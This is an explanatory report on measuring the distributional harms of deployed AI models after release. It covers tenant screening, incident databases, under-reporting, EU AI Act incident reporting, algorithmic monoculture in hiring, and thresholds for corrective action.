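Publishing usage figures is difficult when one customer dominates a market. If a single property-software firm accounts for 90 percent of a model's use in housing, readers could estimate that firm's use even from a total for the whole sector. Statistical agencies often withhold such figures, but doing so here would hide the supplier whose errors could affect the most applicants. The host could instead give the exact figure to a regulator in confidence and publish only that one supplier dominates the sector. The regulator could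 then ask that supplier how often its software rejects applicants and which applicants it rejects.

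## Measuring who gains and who is harmed after release

Suppose the regulator learns that the dominant supplier's software rejects 20 percent of rental applicants. This doesn't show whether the software harmed anyone, because letting agents also rejected people before they had it. To measure the effect, someone has to estimate, for each group separately, how the same applicants would have fared without the software.

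A letting agency with 20 branches could do this by introducing the software at ten randomly chosen branches. The invented figures below show the percentage of applicants whom the agency refused even though they could afford the rent.

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, branches with the software | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Group A, other branches | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Group B, branches with the software | 8 | 11 | +3 |
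| Group B, other branches | 8 | 9 | +1 |

For group B, the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 extra wrong refusals per 100 applicants. For group A, it is one fewer wrong refusal per 100. If the agency had looked only at the branches with the software, it would have blamed the software for all three of B's extra refusals, although one probably had another cause, such as a shortage of flats. Economists call this method difference in differences. It works only while some branches still don't use the software, so the agency has to plan the comparison before the rollout.

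### Who holds the information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes three kinds of information that someone would have to combine. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Information | Who usually has it | Example from tenant screening |
|---|---|---|
| How organisations integrate and use the model | The company hosting the model | Property firms account for 3 percent of activity |
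| How people use an application | The application's developer | Agents request 10,000 scores a month |
| Impacts and incidents | Whoever observes or surveys the people affected | Rejected applicants take two months longer to find a home |

The first two kinds build up automatically as people use the software, and companies already analyse some of them as usage statistics. Someone has to collect the third deliberately. Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead, because companies have little incentive to share what they know and outside researchers can't access most of it. They suggest following the example of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives summary data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys.

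Linking the three kinds of data is harder than collecting each one. Researchers would need to identify the same applicant in both sets of records to connect a low score with a longer housing search, and the applicant may not want a government office to hold that information. A survey of people who agreed to take part would be less intrusive, but it would miss some of the people in the greatest difficulty.

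### Two experiments with opposite results

In a five-month experiment, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random selection of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. The businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

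If the two groups were the same size, a loss of 10 percent and a gain of 15 percent would average out to a gain of 2.5 percent, which an assessor could easily mistake for no effect. The difference seemed to come from which advice each group chose to follow, rather than from the questions they asked or the advice they received. A provider that read every chat, or tested the model for unequal answers before release, would therefore probably have found nothing wrong.

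AI narrowed the productivity gap between workers in a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), which Marciniak (2026) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. A company introduced an AI assistant in stages among 5,172 customer-support agents. With it, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster and in some cases gave slightly worse answers.

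The difference between the tasks may explain the opposite results. A support agent answers fairly well-defined questions, and a weaker agent can do better just by using the suggested reply. The owner of a struggling restaurant has to judge which of several reasonable suggestions suits her business. A general-purpose model does both kinds of work, so an assessor can't assume either that it helps weaker performers or that it harms them.

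Both studies compared people who had access to AI with people who didn't, and such comparisons can miss effects on everyone else. If a Kenyan café used good advice to win customers from the café next door, the study would include the neighbour's loss only if the neighbour was also taking part, and the loss would then make the advice look better than it was. The support agents' results also don't show who gained from the extra work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors caution that a study of one firm can't establish what happens to wages or employment overall. Marciniak also describes research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou on freelancers who did work that text and image generators could also do. After these tools came out, the freelancers lost work and earnings, and a strong record didn't protect them. Many of the people who gained from the tools were presumably their former clients.

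### Call centres and the limits of a trend

Researchers cannot randomly assign chatbots to half the world's call centres, so they often have to work from employment figures. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that the number of call-centre workers was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Across the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

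The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it. Employers may have been reversing earlier overhiring, or moving customers to websites and apps that involve no AI. A better comparison, also from Revelio Labs, is between call-centre employment and other office and administrative jobs in middle-income countries. The two used to move together, but after ChatGPT came out, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes that affected only call centres. One large operator, TP, expects to save €150–170 million a year from a programme that combines AI with other cost-cutting, so even the company might struggle to tell how much of the saving comes from AI.

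Evidence from the Philippines seems to point the other way. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis by the economist Torsten Slok, who found that call-centre employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Slok thinks AI has made each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them. That is possible, but employment might have risen even faster without AI. He also cites a fall in Philippine unemployment from 9 to 4 percent since 2021, which is weak evidence because 2021 was a pandemic year. His call-centre figures may not measure the same jobs as Revelio's, since his total is close to the 1.9 million or so that the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) gives for the country's whole information technology and business process industry.

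The most useful part of Revelio's data for a distributional assessment is what happens to people who leave their jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Whatever is causing the decline, these moves show who is likely to be harmed and what help they might need.

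### What incident databases count

Public databases collect reports of particular harms. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mainly on news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that get into the database

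If use doubles, harms per use fall by a quarter, and journalists report twice as large a share of harms, the number of reported harms triples (2 × 0.75 × 2) even though the product has become safer per use.

The number of cases covered by each entry also varies enormously. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, and the researchers estimated that the 12 together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The sixfold increase in entries measures neither the number of harmful conversations nor the risk per user.

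News stories don't cover everyone equally. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none was by a child. Counts may also become less reliable as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public attention to AI increases reporting, but individual incidents attract less coverage once people are used to the technology.

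Some databases record which groups were harmed. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) found that most incidents in the AI Incident Database at that time affected some groups more than others. Of these incidents, 30 percent had effects that differed by race and 19 percent had effects that differed by sex. These shares show which kinds of unfairness the press has reported, but they don't measure how much risk any group faces.

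### How under-reporting can reverse a result

A group that reports harm less often than another may look safer even if it is harmed more. In a hypothetical example, a screening tool scores 10,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants harmed | 100 | 300 |
| Share of harms reported | 50% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 30 |

The tool harms members of B three times as often as members of A, but a regulator who counts complaints will investigate its effect on A. Members of B might complain less because they have poor English, fear the authorities or don't know that software scored them.

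Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what a regulator can still infer from complaints. The first step is to divide a group's share of the reports by its share of the people affected. If recent migrants make up 20 percent of applicants and send 35 percent of complaints, the result is 1.75. They might just complain more readily, so the regulator assumes an upper limit for that, for instance that they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average applicant. Then:

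relative risk ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

So migrants suffer harm at least 40 percent more often than the average applicant. The researchers tested the method on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to be at higher risk, with only a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

The method works less well for a group that underreports harm. Group B makes up half the applicants but sends only 30 of the 80 reports, or 37.5 percent. The ratio of its share of reports to its share of applicants is 0.75, so the method doesn't flag it. If the regulator knew that B sends half as many reports per harm as the average, it could divide 0.75 by 0.5 to get the true relative risk, 1.5. But it would need another way of finding harms to learn B's reporting rate. It also needs to know who the applicants were, and the maker of a general-purpose model can't supply that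 information as a mortgage lender can.

Drug regulators have faced under-reporting for decades. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that put under-reporting as high as 94 percent. It also describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4 percent of them. If doctors fail to report something that serious, few tenants will report a low score they never saw. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* points out that reporting may also differ by age group.

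Researchers can measure underreporting by following a known group of patients and asking them about side effects. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the rate of reactions found this way with the rate reported unprompted, both per 10,000 daily doses. A housing regulator could similarly follow 1,000 rental applicants for six months and compare the harms it found in each group with the complaints it had received from that group.

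Small losses spread over many people rarely appear in any of these sources. A tenant who loses £20 because a chatbot misstated the rules on deposits probably won't notice the mistake. If she does, she has little reason to spend an hour complaining, and no newspaper will cover it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes a similar point about dependency and subtle persuasion, which build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

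Assessors need large random samples, rather than complaints, to detect small effects. Suppose a letting agency wrongly refuses 4 percent of applicants from one group and 6 percent from another. A study would need about 1,900 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Many letting agencies won't see that many applicants from a small minority in ten years, so someone would have to combine the records of several agencies.

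### What the EU will require companies to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, but only 10 if somebody has died, and 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" affecting several countries.

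The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an incident even if the AI system causes the harm indirectly, for example when credit-scoring software wrongly marks somebody as unreliable and a lender then refuses her a loan. But companies would report violations of rights only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", as when a credit system excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. The Commission wants to spare authorities from receiving many reports that require no action.

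This is reasonable for the authorities, but it means distributional harm may go unreported. One wrong refusal isn't large-scale, and the deadline for reporting a pattern runs from the day the provider becomes aware of it, so a provider that never compares refusals between neighbourhoods may never have anything to report. Article 72 obliges providers to collect and analyse data after a sale, but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, it doesn't say how to analyse it.

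These duties, like the others on high-risk systems, don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, and Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the guidance as a draft. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate reporting duty, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for it. The two kinds of report go to different parts of the EU system, and no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. A bank that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by misusing a chatbot will have to report its own incidents.

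### When the same people fail everywhere

An employer with perfect records of its own applicants still can't see what happens to them at other companies. If many employers screen with the same or similar software, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, it may reject the same people everywhere. To measure this, researchers take applicants who applied for a certain number of positions and work out what share of them got nowhere. They then compare it with the share they would expect if the decisions were independent:

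expected share = rejection rate at position 1 × rejection rate at position 2 × …

If three employers each reject 40 percent of applicants independently, someone who applies to all three has a 6.4 percent chance of being rejected by all of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the employers share one model and one pass mark, that chance rises to 40 percent.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to measure this in real decisions across many employers. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software judged applicants by how they played online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software recommended against 42 percent of the applications, which made a human unlikely to consider them.

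Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation from the software, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate, about 3 percent of those who applied for four would have got none, although the exact figure depends on the positions people chose. The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants who tried a realistic range of jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every job below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

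Even without shared software, some people would face more rejections than chance predicts because they are weaker candidates. The researchers therefore returned to the field experiment with fictitious applications to large American companies, and found that the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally attractive, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. The comparison suggests that shared software adds to repeated rejection, but doesn't show by how much.

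The study is more conclusive about race. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the usual American warning level of 0.8. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11 percent had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. An auditor who pooled the employers' data, as New York City's rules allow, would have missed these disparities.

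Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared software excludes more people overall. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate the first firm ranks second may get the next job. Shared software changes who the ten are, but it needn't concentrate them in one ethnic group, and a single algorithm may be easier to check for bias than 90.

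This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for jobs and flats. Loans are different, because a bank can usually lend to everyone who meets its standard. If every bank wrongly rejects the same borrower, the loan she didn't get may not go to anyone else, so the total number of loans can fall. Even where the number of places is fixed, who ends up with nothing still matters to a distributional assessment.

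The pymetrics records gave each applicant an identifier that stayed the same across employers. The provider of a general-purpose model normally has no such identifier, so it might process one woman's CV for 30 employers without recognising her. Each employer also writes its own instructions, so nobody yet knows how strongly the resulting decisions about the same applicant agree. A provider could test this by running the same 1,000 invented CVs through 50 customers' instructions, with the customers' permission. A regulator would have to collect results from many employers to learn what happens to real people.

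### Deciding in advance what a bad result will lead to

Measurements won't help rejected applicants unless somebody acts on the results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that audits of AI rarely lead to accountability. According to Stein and colleagues, incident reporting in health care works best when an organisation connects it to standard corrective actions.

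One such action is to stop when a measure crosses a threshold set in advance. The letting agency could decide to suspend scoring if any group's rate of wrong refusals exceeds the rate for everyone else by 3 percentage points. The threshold has to suit the amount of data. If the true rate is 5 percent for everyone and the agency compares two groups of 100 people, the first group's rate will be at least 3 points above the second's by chance about one time in five. With 500 people in each group, this happens less than one time in 50. Ignoring small groups to avoid false alarms would leave them unprotected, so when a gap appears in a group of 100, the agency could read their files instead of suspending scoring.

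Mengesha and colleagues propose a response for each combination of trends in use and harm per use. If both are rising, regulators should intervene urgently. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, existing safeguards may be working and should be monitored. If use is falling but harm per use is rising, the remaining users need targeted protection. If both are falling, the current approach can continue. Where the evidence is too poor even for a rough estimate, they want assessors to say so, because missing data can otherwise be mistaken for evidence of safety.

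A new version of the model should trigger a new assessment. The agency could run its last 2,000 applications through the old and new versions and count how many results change. If the new version refuses 60 people whom the old one accepted, and 45 of them belong to group B, which makes up a fifth of the applicants, the agency should find out why before it switches. Updates can also destroy evidence. Under the draft EU guidance, a software update during an investigation may count as an alteration that the provider must report to the authorities beforehand, so a provider that changes its model every few weeks has good reason to keep the old versions.

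Drug-safety monitoring already has more of these parts in place.

| | Drugs | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Doses sold or prescribed | Providers' own records, mostly unpublished |
| Reports of harm | From doctors and patients to companies and regulators | Mainly news stories, plus company reports under a few laws |
| Check for missing reports | Studies that follow known patients | Occasional research |
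| Product | Usually stays the same for years | May change within weeks |
| Response | New warnings or withdrawal | Mostly up to the provider or deployer |

Even this system reacts slowly when doctors don't report, and a patient, unlike many rejected tenants, at least knows what she was given.

Withdrawing a product doesn't help the people it has already harmed. The draft EU guidance requires providers to investigate and correct the problem, and gives authorities seven days to take appropriate measures, but it doesn't guarantee a rejected applicant a new decision. The agency could reconsider every applicant it rejected while the fault lasted and offer the next suitable flat to those it had wronged. If the fault lay in the model, the provider should warn its other customers, since their applicants may need the same offer.

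Someone also needs the authority to stop a harmful use without the sales department's approval. A provider that runs its own model has an advantage over a drug company here, because it can block tenant screening within hours and leave tutoring available. But if landlords have downloaded the model, a regulator would have to deal with them directly.
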